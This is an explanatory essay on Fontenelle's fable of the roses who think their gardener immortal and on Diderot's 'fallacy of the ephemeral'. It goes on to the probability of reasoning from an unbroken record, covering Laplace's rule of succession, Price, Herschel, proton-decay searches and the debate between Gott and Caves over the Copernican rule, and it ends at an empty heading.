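# Fontenelle's rose: concluding from a short record that something lasts forever

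## What Fontenelle and Diderot wrote

Fontenelle's rose is a fable about roses that live for one day and try to work out how long their gardener will live. No rose has ever known him to die or even look different, so the roses decide that he is immortal. The French writer Bernard de Fontenelle (1657–1757) invented the fable for a book on astronomy in 1686. In 1769 the philosopher Denis Diderot, chief editor of the *Encyclopédie*, named the mistake. People reason this way all the time, and they are often right to. For example, most people expect a bridge to be standing tomorrow because it has stood so far. The reasoning becomes unreliable when people have observed only a small part of a thing's life and conclude that it will last forever.

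Fontenelle wrote *Entretiens sur la pluralité des mondes* (*Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*) mainly for people who knew no science. A philosopher staying at a country house walks in the park after supper with his hostess, a marquise. Over several evenings he explains that the Earth is a planet, that the Moon and the other planets probably have inhabitants, and that the stars are suns with worlds of their own. The physics comes from Descartes, who held that each star sits at the centre of a vortex, a whirlpool of matter that carries its planets round. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Fontenelle, Bernard le Bovyer de* counts the book among the earliest works of popular science and lists three English translations from 1687 and 1688.

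### Suns that go out

The roses appear on the fifth evening, in a conversation about dead stars. The philosopher hopes that the Marquise will at least pity people whose sun goes out. She had no idea that suns could go out, and asks him to spare her the thought. So he tries gentler explanations for the stars that ancient observers saw and nobody sees any more. One is that such a star is dark on one side and turns on its axis, but then it would come back on a regular schedule, and some stars do not. Another is that it has drifted into the depths of the sky, but then it would vanish once and stay away for a long time, whereas some stars flicker in and out for a good while before they disappear altogether. The explanation he is left with is that suns dim, rekindle and finally die.

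Descartes had explained how the Sun could go dark. He thought sunspots were a kind of scum, which could thicken and join up until it formed a crust around the whole Sun. People said this had nearly happened already, since the Sun was pale for a year after Caesar's death. The Marquise says that in the mornings she will now check whether the Sun is pale, instead of looking in her mirror to see whether she is. The narrator tells her not to worry, because it takes time to ruin a world. She replies that time is then all it takes, and he admits that she is right.

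Fontenelle argues that all the matter in the universe is in motion, and that wherever there is motion there must be change, slow or quick, "dans des temps proportionnés à l'effet" (in times proportioned to the effect). If that is right, very large things change very slowly, and a short record will show no change whether or not one is coming.

Fontenelle then turns to the ancients, who believed that the heavenly bodies could never change because they had not yet seen them change. The classic statement of this belief is in Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, book I, chapter 3. Aristotle argues there mainly from the nature of circular motion, not from observation. Circular motion has no opposite, so the heavenly body, which moves in a circle, has none either. Since things come into being and perish by way of opposites, it can do neither. He then adds that the senses agree, since in all past time,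 as far as inherited records reach, no change appears in the outermost heaven or in any of its parts. Fontenelle attacks only this supporting argument, which is a little unfair to Aristotle, though he had dealt with Aristotle's physics on the first evening, mostly by ridicule. There the philosopher in Fontenelle's dialogue explains that the heavens had to be solid crystal because Aristotle had found that solidity belonged to the nobility of their nature, and that comets would have smashed all of it.

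On whether the ancients had had time to make sure by experience, the philosopher says, "Les Anciens étaient jeunes auprès de nous" (compared with us, the ancients were young). Fontenelle was fond of this idea, and Mullet (2012), in *Fontenelle et l'Histoire*, quotes a fuller version from the *Digression on the Ancients and Moderns* of 1687. There Fontenelle pictures humanity as one man who has lived since the beginning of the world, passed through childhood and youth, and is now in his prime. He admits that the comparison breaks down, because this man will have no old age. That claim is odd coming from the inventor of the roses, but he bases it on the way sound ideas accumulate from one generation to the next, not on the fact that humanity has yet to grow old.

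### The roses' argument

The philosopher imagines that roses wrote histories and left memoirs to one another. The first roses would have drawn a portrait of their gardener, and later roses would have compared it with him and passed it on. After more than fifteen thousand rose-ages, each the one-day life of a rose, no rose would have changed the portrait. The roses would then say that they have always seen the same gardener, that no one in the memory of roses has seen any other, and that he has always been made as he is. They would conclude that he surely does not die as they do, or even change.

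Everything up to the word "surely" is a report, and in the fable the reports are true. The only deaths the roses know are their own, which take a day, and a gardener who aged that fast would look different by noon. Fifteen thousand identical portraits therefore show that he ages more slowly than a rose, but he could still age and die over a longer period. In the rest of this report, "the roses' argument" means the step from "no rose has recorded a change in the gardener" to "the gardener does not die".

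Fontenelle says that this argument would have more foundation than the ancients' reasoning about the sky, and in terms of lifetimes he is right. Fifteen thousand human lives of sixty years each come to 900,000 years, and no ancient astronomer had records remotely that long. Even so, he would not trust it. If the heavens had shown no change down to his own day, and looked as if they were made to last forever, he would still wait for longer experience. He asks why our own duration, which is only an instant, should be the measure of any other, and whether a thing that has lasted a hundred thousand times longer than we do (six million years, on the same reckoning) must last always. He answers, "On n'est pas si aisément éternel" (one is not eternal as easily as that).

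In the next sentence, Fontenelle says that a thing would have to outlast a great many human ages, laid end to end, "pour commencer à donner quelque signe d'immortalité", to *begin* to give some sign of immortality. So he accepts a long record as some evidence of immortality, though much weaker evidence than the ancients thought, and never proof. English readers may have missed this concession because it disappears in *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, Elizabeth Gunning's 1803 translation, where ages upon ages "would scarcely be any indication of immortality". Gunning also changes the roses to "flowers".

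The familiar French text, with "quinze mille" (fifteen thousand), includes the sixth evening, which Fontenelle added when Michel Guerout published the enlarged *Entretiens* in Paris in 1687. The number may therefore date from the 1686 edition or from a later printing.

The Marquise goes further than her teacher. She compares the worlds to the roses, which are born and die in a garden one after another, because she thinks comparing them to the gardener would do them too much honour. If old stars vanish, she expects new ones to appear, since the species has to repair itself. He agrees and tells her not to fear for the species, because matter scattered from dead suns may gather elsewhere and start a new world.

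Fontenelle also has evidence, which he presents as more than conjecture (Gunning's English translation has the opposite, "we can only form conjectures"). He says that astronomers had spent nearly a hundred years looking through telescopes at a sky the ancients never saw, and that almost every constellation had changed perceptibly, with the most changes in the Milky Way. This evidence was weaker than he made it sound. The astronomer Jérôme de Lalande, who annotated the edition that Gunning translated, wrote in a footnote to the claim, "This is not proved." Another of Lalande's notes mentions better evidence, the stars that flared up in 1572 and 1604 and then went out. Astronomers now know that both were supernovae, or exploding stars. A single change is enough to refute the claim that the heavens *never* change, so the doubtful changes in the Milky Way add very little to these two cases.

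### Diderot and the fallacy of the ephemeral

In Fontenelle's passage, the roses say that they have seen only this gardener. The famous line usually attributed to him, that in the memory of a rose no one has seen a gardener die, comes from Diderot's *D'Alembert's Dream*. Diderot wrote the dialogue in 1769, and one of its medical curiosities comes from a newspaper of 4 September that year.

The speakers are real people. The mathematician Jean d'Alembert is asleep behind his bed-curtains after a bad night. His friend Julie de L'Espinasse has written down what he said in his sleep, and she reads it to the doctor, Théophile de Bordeu, who finds it sensible. D'Alembert has been dreaming about John Needham, an English priest whose experiments seemed to show living things arising from dead matter. In Needham's drop of water, generations of tiny creatures come and go within moments. D'Alembert takes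 the Earth for a larger drop, where the same thing happens more slowly. He asks who knows what races of animals came before ours, or will come after. In an ugly aside about the peoples of the Arctic, he wonders whether they show a species dying out, and then whether every animal species is doing the same. All the animals now living might pass away, and the sediment they left might need a few million centuries to produce new ones. He warns himself not to judge the great work of nature hastily, and to beware of the fallacy of the ephemeral.

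L'Espinasse stops reading to ask what that is. Bordeu, the doctor, answers that it occurs "when a transitory being believes in the immortality of things". She asks if it is like Fontenelle's rose, which said that "no one had ever seen a gardener die". Bordeu says it is exactly that, and thinks her remark both deft and profound. She is quoting Fontenelle from memory and improves his line.

Diderot had come close to this idea in his *Letter on the Blind* (1749), which also uses the mayfly, *éphémère* in French. In it, the dying blind mathematician Nicholas Saunderson compares a clergyman's judgment of how long the world lasts to a mayfly's judgment of how long the clergyman lasts. The world is eternal to the clergyman, Saunderson tells him, just as the clergyman is eternal to a creature that lives for an instant. He adds that the insect is the more reasonable of the two because it has the evidence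 of an enormous succession of generations, which is the same point Fontenelle made about the roses and the ancients.

Fontenelle accepted that individual suns die but reassured the Marquise that the species of suns would carry on. In the *Dream*, though, Diderot uses the fable to cast doubt on the permanence of species too. He still makes one exception, since his dreamer says that everything passes and "only the totality remains", which Diderot could not have learned from any record either.

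The warning is a good one, but Diderot's own examples show its limits. He used it to defend two ideas against the objection that nobody has ever seen such a thing happen. He was right about the first, that whole species disappear, and within thirty years Georges Cuvier was arguing from fossil bones that kinds of elephant had died out. The second, that large animals had once sprung from fermenting matter and might do so again, was wrong. The warning applies equally to both ideas because it shows only that a short record cannot rule them out, so other evidence was needed to decide which to believe.

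L'Espinasse's version is shorter and funnier than the original, and it became the better-known one. In 1885 the English poet Austin Dobson published "A Fancy from Fontenelle", which has a French subtitle. The Daily Gardener's *A Review of Henry Austin Dobson's Rose Poem* translates it as "As far as any rose could remember, no gardener had ever died." Dobson credited Fontenelle, but the wording is Diderot's. Newspapers around the world reprinted the poem.

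The change of wording also affects the logic. Fontenelle's roses draw a conclusion about the one gardener they know. Diderot's rose speaks of *a* gardener, which allows for a garden with several, and learning from many cases at once differs from watching a single one. Diderot also leaves out the conclusion and keeps only the claim that no rose has seen a gardener die, which is true.

### One gardener, 15,000 days

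From here on, this report uses an example that combines Fontenelle's single gardener with Diderot's question of death. Roses have recorded one gardener alive on 15,000 successive days, about 41 years, and no rose has seen him die. Each entry is correct and records only that he was alive. The example leaves out the portraits because a real gardener would have turned grey over 41 years, and roses who compared the first portrait with the latest would have had a hint that Fontenelle does not allow them.

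*Induction* is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as future cases. Unlike a proof in geometry, an induction can start from true premises and still reach a false conclusion. Fontenelle did not object to induction itself. Earlier on the same fifth evening, his philosopher says that when two things are alike in everything he can see, he may believe them alike in what he cannot see, provided nothing else stands in the way. By that rule he wrongly concludes that the Moon is inhabited, because it resembles the Earth. In the case of the roses, his belief that all matter is in motion and must change sooner or later stands in the way.

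The *hazard* is the chance that a thing still in existence ends in the next unit of time, here a day. Immortality means a hazard of zero on every day to come, which is a much stronger claim than a very small hazard. If the gardener's chance of dying were one in a million each day, he would live a million days on average, or some 2,700 years. He would very probably outlive fifteen thousand roses, one after another, but he would still die eventually. The hazard can also change over time. For human beings past childhood it rises with age, which the roses could not have learned from this record.

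A *prior* is the set of probabilities that someone gives to the possible answers before taking the record into account. Fontenelle attached no numbers to his beliefs, but he knew that belief comes in degrees. On the sixth evening the philosopher remarks that common clocks show only the hours while finer ones show the minutes, and that in the same way most minds can tell the likely from the certain but only fine ones feel the steps in between. Much of Fontenelle's dispute with Aristotle is about priors. Someone who starts from a heavenly substance that has no opposite, and so cannot perish, already expects the sky not to change. Fontenelle starts from matter in motion, and concludes from the same unchanging sky only that he has not waited long enough. The roses' priors can differ too. A rose who has watched every other living thing in the garden wither by evening will think an undying gardener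 very unlikely before she opens the archive, while one who has always thought of gardeners as a different order of being may think it quite likely.

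## What an unbroken record supports

A rose who reads all 15,000 entries might conclude that the gardener will be alive tomorrow, that he has a long time left, or that he will never die. It is easy to move from one conclusion to the next, and Fontenelle's roses go straight to the last. The entries make it nearly certain that he will be alive tomorrow, but give only about even odds that he will live another 41 years. They support immortality only if the roses already had some reason to think it possible.

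### The rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace explained the method in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), using an urn that holds two balls. He treats it as equally likely that both are white or that one is white and one black. Someone draws a ball twice, putting it back each time, and gets white both times. This result was certain if both balls are white and had a chance of 1/4 if only one is, so the probability that both are white is now 4/5, and the probability that only one is white is 1/5. The next draw is certain to be white if both balls are white and has a 1/2 chance of being white if only one is. The total chance of white is therefore 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2, or 9/10.

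The gardener needs more than two hypotheses. Let θ be the chance that he survives any given day, so that his hazard is 1 − θ, and assume that it stays the same from day to day. Suppose the roses have no idea what θ is and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which statisticians call a *uniform prior*. For any particular θ, the chance of surviving n days in a row is θⁿ. Averaged over all the values of θ, this comes to

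∫₀¹ θⁿ dθ = 1/(n + 1).

By the same calculation, the chance of surviving n days and then m more is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by the chance of surviving the first n days gives the chance of m more days for a gardener who has already survived n:

(n + 1)/(n + m + 1).

When m is 1, this is (n + 1)/(n + 2), Laplace's *rule of succession*.

After a record of n = 15,000 days, the chance that the gardener survives one more day is 0.99993. The chance that he survives another 15,000 days is about 0.50, and the chance for another 150,000 is about 0.09. As the number of further days m grows, this chance shrinks towards zero, so the chance that he never dies is zero. It was also zero before the record began, because a uniform prior on θ gives no weight to the single value θ = 1.

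A finite version of the calculation gives much the same result, so the trouble doesn't come from infinity. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes how the philosopher C. D. Broad redid the calculation in 1918 for a limited number of cases. If the first n cases out of N all agree, the chance that all N do is (n + 1)/(N + 1). So if "always" means only ten million days, about 27,000 years, the chance that the gardener lasts that long is 0.15%.

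The choice of prior matters little for predicting whether the rose survives tomorrow, but it matters a lot for predicting whether she survives another 15,000 days, or about 41 years. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* gives the formula for another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight on values of θ near 0 and 1. With that prior, the risk of death tomorrow falls from 1 in 15,002 to 1 in 30,002, and the chance of another 15,000 days rises from 0.50 to about 0.71.

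The roses can also ask, without using a prior, which hazards they can rule out. If the gardener's daily hazard were h, the chance of 15,000 days without a death would be (1 − h) to the power 15,000. This is 5% when h is about 1 in 5,000. A larger hazard would produce such a record less than 5% of the time, so at the usual 95% level the roses can reject only hazards above about 1 in 5,000. A hazard of 1 in 5,000 means an average remaining life of 5,000 days, so after 41 years without a death, the roses still can't rule out that their gardener has, on average, a little under 14 years left.

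### Price's newcomer and Laplace's sunrise

The best-known example of this kind of calculation is the sunrise. Zabell traces it at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who used it in 1739. Richard Price, the minister who published his late friend Thomas Bayes's essay on probability in 1763, was the first to put numbers to it. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, finds that Price wrote roughly half of the essay himself, including the appendix with all its numerical examples.

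In the appendix, Price imagines a person newly brought into the world who has to learn the course of nature by watching it. The newcomer sees the Sun, loses it the first night, and has no idea whether it will come back. After one return, the odds are 3 to 1 that another return is more likely than not. After a million returns, they are 2^1,000,000 to 1. The actual odds of the next return are much less certain. Price finds a slightly better than even chance that they are at least 1.4 million to 1, and also a slightly better than even chance that they are at most 1.6 million to 1. He adds that no finite number of returns could make the newcomer certain, and that however constant nature has been, there is always some reason against concluding that it will stay so forever.

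Hume had argued that uniform experience counts against every report of a miracle, and Stigler shows that Price took up the calculation to answer him. A long run without exceptions makes an exception improbable, but Price argued that it never makes one impossible. In a follow-up letter of 1764, he warned philosophers against accepting even correct conclusions "with more assurance than the number of experiments will warrant", and the roses' argument has much the same fault.

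Laplace took the start of history to be 5,000 years ago, or 1,826,213 days, and put the odds on tomorrow's sunrise at 1,826,214 to one. These odds are meant for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises. Critics have mocked him for the figure ever since, usually without quoting his next sentence, which says that the number is incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons and sees that nothing at present can interrupt it.

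The philosopher John Norton points out that the calculation assumes the sunrises are independent of one another. Sunrises all come from one turning Earth, so they aren't like separate draws from an urn. Knowing this gives someone much better grounds for expecting the Sun to rise tomorrow than counting past mornings does.

Knowledge of causes lowers the gardener's odds. The rule of succession gives him an even chance of lasting another 15,000 days. But if he took the job at fifteen, he is now 56 and would be 97 by then. Few men of 56 live that long, so his chances are far below a half.

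### When the roses could be right

A probability of zero seems too low for "always", whatever the record, and people objected early on. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) quotes the English mathematician Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work. De Morgan calculated that if 100 cases have all agreed and 1,000 remain, the odds are 1,000 to 101 against all the rest agreeing too. He admitted that this clashed with everyone's expectations. He attributed this to the other knowledge people bring, such as a belief that nature follows uniform laws, and said the rule gives only a minimum for someone who has no such knowledge.

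In the twentieth century, the geophysicist and probability theorist Harold Jeffreys said that the rule's low confidence "does not correspond to my state of belief or anybody else's". He and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch proposed giving the general law its own prior probability, separate from the spread of values between 0 and 1. Laplace's two-ball urn in effect already did this, since "both white" started with a probability of 1/2.

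For the roses, the general law is that the gardener never dies. If it is true, a record of 15,000 days without a death was certain. Under the uniform prior, the chance of such a record was 1/15,001. The record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of immortality by 15,001. Reasoning correctly from this record, a rose who starts with a 1% probability of immortality ends at 99.3%, while one who starts at one in a million ends at about 1.5%.

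| The gardener lives for | No separate prior on "never dies" | Prior of one in a million | Prior of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one more day | 0.99993 | 0.99993 | 0.9999996 |
| 15,000 more days | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.997 |
| 150,000 more days | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.994 |
| ever | 0 | 0.015 | 0.993 |

So the roses' argument can be a good one if they start with a fair amount of belief in immortal gardeners. But the 99.3% makes the argument look stronger than it is, because almost any hypothesis would do well against the mortal alternative. Under a uniform prior, a mortal gardener is as likely as not to have a hazard above one half, and such a gardener would seldom last the week.

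Suppose a more careful rose also gives 1% to a mortal gardener with a one-in-a-million chance of dying each day, and spreads the other 98% evenly as before. Such a gardener had a 98.5% chance of surviving all 15,000 days, so the rose ends up giving about 50% to immortality and 49% to a gardener who will live another 2,700 years or so on average. The record rules out short-lived gardeners but barely distinguishes a very long-lived one from an immortal one.

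Wagenmakers and colleagues make the same point with a formula. They use a parameter α to set how far the prior under mortality leans towards survival (α = 1 is the uniform prior). They find that the record multiplies the odds on the general law by n/α + 1. If the roses had expected a mortal gardener to have a daily hazard of about 1 in 15,000, α would be about 15,000 and the factor would be 2. The rose who began with 1% confidence in the law would end with about 2%.

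A high prior on "always" is easier to defend for some claims than for others. Wagenmakers and colleagues use the example of the Goldbach conjecture, unproved when they wrote, which states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers had checked it up to 4 × 10¹⁸ without finding an exception. Numbers don't change over time, and many statements about them hold without exception, so there is good reason to give the conjecture a substantial prior. The roses have no comparable reason to believe that a gardener lives forever, only the fact that he is very unlike a rose.

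### Lifetimes or years

Fontenelle thought the roses had better grounds than the ancient astronomers, but whether he was right depends on the unit of time. Two thousand years of star records cover about 33 sixty-year human lives, while the roses' record covers 15,000 rose lives. Under the rule of succession, the probability that things will stay as they are for another 33 of the observer's own lifetimes is 99.8% for the roses and about 51% for the astronomers.

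The result is reversed when the records are measured in years. The roses' archive covers 41 years, so at the 95% level they can exclude only a yearly chance of death above about 1 in 14 for the gardener. Two thousand years without any change in the sky would exclude a yearly chance of change above about 1 in 670. Neither record is much evidence of immortality. Fontenelle refused to measure other things by our own duration, so he shouldn't have counted in rose-ages. The observer's lifespan affects how far ahead she cares to look, but not how long the gardener lasts.

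Fontenelle's comparison leaves out another advantage of the astronomers, who were watching many stars while the roses had one gardener. Ptolemy's second-century catalogue lists about a thousand stars. If all of them had shone for 2,000 years, and if stars are much alike, the astronomers would have two million star-years of experience and could rule out a chance above about 1 in 670,000 that a given star goes out in a given year.

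### Many gardens at once

Short-lived observers can make up for their short records by pooling them. Suppose that every gardener's career lasts exactly 15,000 days and that careers start at random times. On any given day, each gardener then has a 1 in 15,000 chance of being on his last. If one rose in each of 45,000 gardens watches for a single day, the roses should see three careers end on average, and they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. They don't need an archive, but they must be able to compare notes before nightfall, and a rose whose gardener dies must still be able to report it.

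Watching many gardens would also show the roses gardeners of every age, so they could work out what a gardener's whole career looks like. The astronomer William Herschel applied this idea to the sky, which he too compared to a garden, in *Catalogue of a Second Thousand of New Nebulae and Clusters of Stars* (1789). He had found well over two thousand nebulae and star clusters, some loose and some tightly packed. He argued that gravity, or a similar force, had pulled the stars of each cluster together. The longer such a force acts, the more it compresses a cluster, so the more compressed of two otherwise similar clusters must be older.

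William Herschel wrote that the heavens "resemble a luxuriant garden", with plants at every stage of growth. He suggested that seeing many plants at once, each at a different stage of life, is almost the same as watching one plant from germination to decay. Astronomers could thus "extend the range of our experience to an immense duration". Hoskin (2009), in *The Cosmology of William Herschel*, gives him much of the credit for replacing a clockwork universe with one in which stars and clusters develop and age.

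The method works only if the specimens are all of one kind. Herschel recognized this risk, noting that an oak may still be young at an age when a shrub is already dying, and that a cluster of a thousand stars should mature sooner than one of a million. He was less careful about an assumption he had adopted a few years earlier, that every nebula was a cluster of stars too distant to see individually. Hoskin recounts that in November 1790 Herschel found a star surrounded by a faint glow that he could explain only as a cloud of luminous matter rather than a cluster of stars.

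Herschel had taken planetary nebulae, small round nebulae that look like the disc of a planet, for extremely old clusters close to collapse. He now decided that one of them was a new star condensing out of the cloud, which moved it from the end of his sequence to the beginning. Modern astronomers have moved it again, because they think a planetary nebula is gas thrown off by a dying star. They also know that most loose clusters drift apart instead of tightening, and that many of Herschel's other nebulae are whole galaxies. He was right that the sky on a single night contains objects of many ages, but he couldn't tell just by looking at it which ones were stages in the same process.

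The roses would face the same problem. If they saw a gardener die three gardens away, his death would be strong evidence about their own gardener only if the two were the same sort of being. A rose who believed her gardener was unique could hear of the death and still believe he was immortal.

Physicists use the method on protons, where the case for treating them all as a single kind is much stronger. Several theories that try to unify the forces of nature predict that protons eventually decay. The predicted lifetimes are vastly longer than the age of the universe, about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years, so waiting for one particular proton to decay is hopeless. Instead, physicists use the Super-Kamiokande detector to monitor a tank of 50,000 tons of very pure water under a mountain in Japan. Light sensors on the walls would detect the flashes from a decay. The searches use the middle 22,500 tons, which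 contain about 7.5 × 10³³ protons. If protons lasted 10³³ years on average, seven or eight of them would decay there every year.

The Super-Kamiokande detector has recorded no convincing proton decay since it started in 1996. In the latest search, dated 1 September 2026, Liu, Terada and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay into a single charged antilepton*, looked for protons decaying into one invisible particle and a positron, the electron's antimatter counterpart. They used all the data from 1996 to 2020, when the tank held pure water, and found nothing beyond the background from atmospheric neutrinos. They conclude at the 90% confidence level that the proton's average lifetime is more than 1.72 × 10³³ years if this is the only way it can decay, about double the previous limit.

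Some decays are easier to recognise and give stronger limits. Abe, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0π0 and p → μ+π0π0*, put the lifetime above 7.2 × 10³³ years for decay into a positron and two neutral pions, which are short-lived particles. They found one candidate event, about as many as the neutrino background would produce. *Search for proton decay via p→e+η and p→μ+η* (2024) reports a limit of 1.4 × 10³⁴ years for decay into a positron and an eta meson, another short-lived particle. That limit comes from 6,050 days of observation, well under half as many days as the roses observed their gardener.

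By finding no proton decays, Super-Kamiokande and earlier experiments have ruled out the simplest unified theories, which, as Liu and colleagues explain, predicted decays that should have shown up by now. More elaborate theories put the lifetime beyond the present limits, and a larger detector, Hyper-Kamiokande, will test longer lifetimes. *UV cut-off of the Standard Model and proton decays* (2026) gives its projected reach for decay into an antimuon and a neutral pion as 7.7 × 10³⁴ years. Physicists publish the shortest lifetime that the data still allow, and don't treat the lack of observed decays as proof that protons last forever.

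Liu and colleagues assume that every proton in the water is equally likely to decay, whether it sits in hydrogen or in oxygen. Physicists have good reason to think so, since no experiment has found one proton that differs from another. The calculation also depends on protons not becoming more likely to decay as they age. Nearly all of them formed soon after the Big Bang, so they are about the same age, like gardeners whom 45,000 gardens hired on the same morning. If protons had a fixed lifespan, as the gardeners in the example do, those in the tank could all survive for ages and then decay almost at once. In quantum theory, though, a particle that can decay has practically the same chance of doing so in any year, however old it is. That is why physicists can infer anything about 10³⁴ years from a few thousand days of observation.

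## What the gardener's age predicts

An old proton is no more likely to decay than a young one, so its age doesn't help predict how long it will last. The Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott (1993), in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*, argued that for many other things age is enough to make a forecast. Under his rule, something that has lasted for a time t has probability 1/(1 + Y) of lasting at least Y times t longer. Suppose for now that the roses began their archive on the gardener's first day, so that 15,000 days is both the length of the record and his age in the garden.

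### Arriving at a random moment

The rule assumes that the observer is equally likely to arrive at any moment of the total time T that the thing lasts. The fraction already past, t/T, is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The thing lasts at least Yt longer if T is at least (1 + Y)t, which means that t/T is at most 1/(1 + Y). The chance of that is 1/(1 + Y).

With Y = 1, the gardener has an even chance of living another 15,000 days. The rose has a 50% chance of living in the middle half of the gardener's life. If a quarter of his life has passed, his future is three times as long as his past, and if three quarters have passed, it is a third as long. The 50% range is therefore 5,000 to 45,000 more days. For 95%, the factors are 1/39 and 39, so the range is 385 days to about 1,600 years.

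The rule of succession gives almost the same answers. For another 15,000 days, the two chances differ by less than 0.00002.

As Y grows, the chance shrinks to zero, so Gott's rule gives the gardener no chance of lasting forever, whereas the roses were certain he would. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, Gott (2007) makes the same argument about the musical *Cats*, whose slogan was "Now and Forever". If *Cats* ran forever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would find it almost as old as the universe, and the audiences of 1993 would have been absurdly early. This reasoning is related to the doomsday argument, which reasons from a person's place in the order of births. Gott's formula alone can't refute the roses, because it assumes that the observer arrives at a random point in a life that ends.

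### Berlin, Broadway and the human race

Gott thought of the rule in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. In *A grim reckoning* (1997), he recalls telling a friend that the wall had a 50% chance of lasting between two and two-thirds and 24 more years. It came down 20 years later.

On 27 May 1993, the day his paper appeared, Gott listed the 44 Broadway and off-Broadway shows then running. Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that 42 of them had closed by 2016, all within Gott's 95% ranges. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663. Gott also tried the rule on the 313 heads of state and government in power that day. By his 2007 paper, it had held for 295 of them and failed for 17, with one case still open.

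Queen Elizabeth II, one of the 313, closely resembled the roses' gardener. She had reigned for 15,086 days, and Gott predicted that she would reign for between 386 and 588,354 more. She reigned for another 10,696 days, until her death in September 2022.

Gott took the human species to be 200,000 years old and predicted that it would last at least 5,100 more years and at most 7.8 million. He pointed out that its total lifespan would then be similar to that of other mammal species, which last two million years on average. He used the forecast, which nobody will be able to check for a long time, to argue for a colony on Mars.

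The successes are less impressive than they look, because the top of each 95% range is 1,521 times the bottom. The forecasts of long survival are much easier to doubt. For example, the same rule implies that the Queen had a one in three chance of reigning past her 149th birthday.

### The dogs of New Mexico

Carlton Caves, a physicist at the University of New Mexico, read about the rule in *The New Yorker* and decided it had to be wrong. He set out his objection in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) and simplified it in a 2008 paper with nearly the same title.

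Imagine a great many gardens whose gardeners started at all sorts of times. On any given day, about half the gardeners at work are in the first half of their time. Caves accepts this, but it is a statement about gardeners of every age together. A rose who knows that hers has reached day 15,000 should compare him only with others who have reached day 15,000. How many of those will see day 30,000 depends on how long gardeners last. If S(t) is the chance, before anyone looks at a record, that a gardener lasts beyond t, then the chance that one of age t lasts at least Yt longer is

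S((1 + Y)t) / S(t).

This equals 1/(1 + Y) at every age only if S(t) falls as 1/t, so that half as many gardeners last twice as long and a third as many last three times as long. The uniform prior behind the rule of succession assumes almost the same thing, which is why the two methods agree.

In one of Caves's examples, a prisoner knows that poison gas will fill the room when a timer reaches 30 minutes, and wakes to find it at 20. Gott's rule gives a two in three chance that at least ten minutes remain, but the prisoner already knows that exactly ten remain.

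Once the rose knows her gardener's age, knowing that she arrived at random tells her nothing more about how long he will last. Suppose that half of all gardeners last 20,000 days and half last 40,000, and that she finds hers on day 15,000. A random arrival is twice as likely to fall within a long career as within a short one, but half as likely to fall on day 15,000 of it, because that is one day in 40,000 rather than one in 20,000. The two effects cancel and the odds stay even. Neither kind of gardener can last another 30,000 days, but Gott's rule gives that outcome a chance of one in three.

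In 1999 Caves collected the birth dates of 24 dogs belonging to people in his department and had the list notarized. Six were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of the six that it would not live to twice its age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. By Gott's rule each dog had an even chance, so Gott could expect to gain $3,000 (the 2000 paper mistakenly gives $6,000). Gott declined, saying "I just don't do bets" (Glanz 2000, *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything*). When Caves checked in the early summer of 2008, all six dogs were dead, and he would have won every bet.

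Gott replied that the oldest dogs in a sample are special by definition. He said the rule applies to a dog picked at random, or to all 24 dogs, and he expected his 95% ranges to hold for at least 22 of them. Caves agrees that the rule works for a group chosen without regard to age, but he objects that Gott makes forecasts for single things of known age and then wants to test them only on the whole group. Caves seems to be right. If a twelve-year-old dog had an even chance of reaching age 24, it would have that chance no matter how it was chosen.

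Ord explains how the rule can do well in tests and still give bad forecasts. Suppose a gardener lasts exactly 20,000 days, and every day a new rose predicts that he has at least as long left as he has already had. The first 10,000 roses are right and the last 10,000 are wrong. Half of the predictions come true, as Gott's rule implies, and the same would be true however long his career lasted. But the rose of day 15,000 predicts at least 15,000 more days when he has only 5,000 left.

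### What the two sides agree on

*Gott's Doomsday Argument* (Monton and Roush, 2001) called the argument self-refuting, but in January 2005 the philosopher Bradley Monton added a note saying that he now thought it mostly right. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* (2006), defend it with a story about a visitor to a park full of geysers. She knows nothing about how long geysers erupt, but a clock stands beside each one. In Gott's retelling, one geyser has been going for 10 minutes and another for 10 years. The visitor would not be surprised if the ten-minute geyser stopped, but she would be astonished to arrive just in time to see the ten-year one stop.

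Monton and Kierland answer Caves by distinguishing two priors. Caves's prior covers all the geysers that ever erupt, so he has to adjust for the visitor's greater chance of meeting a long-lasting one. The visitor could instead start from a prior about the geysers erupting now, which already includes that adjustment. If she has no idea whether such eruptions last minutes or centuries, she can give equal weight to each tenfold range of total durations, and Gott's rule follows. Caves gets the same result in his own equations, so the two sides agree on the mathematics.

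They also agree about when to use the rule. Caves calls it "your best bet" for something with no identifiable time scale. Gott says that statistics on past lifetimes work better where they exist, and that nobody should use his rule at a wedding, because the guests have come specifically to see the marriage begin. Monton and Kierland think his exact figures seldom apply, and defend only the looser claim that in many cases an older thing probably has longer left. They accept that older adults probably have less time left than younger ones.

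How often anyone knows so little is still disputed. Caves finds a time scale in almost everything Gott discusses, such as a human generation for governments and magazines. Gott says he assumes only that he doesn't know the scale, not that there is none. Roses that have met one gardener and know nothing about people are about as ignorant as the rule requires. An even chance of another 15,000 days is a reasonable forecast for them, but it would be a poor one for anybody who had met a second gardener.

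### The Lindy effect

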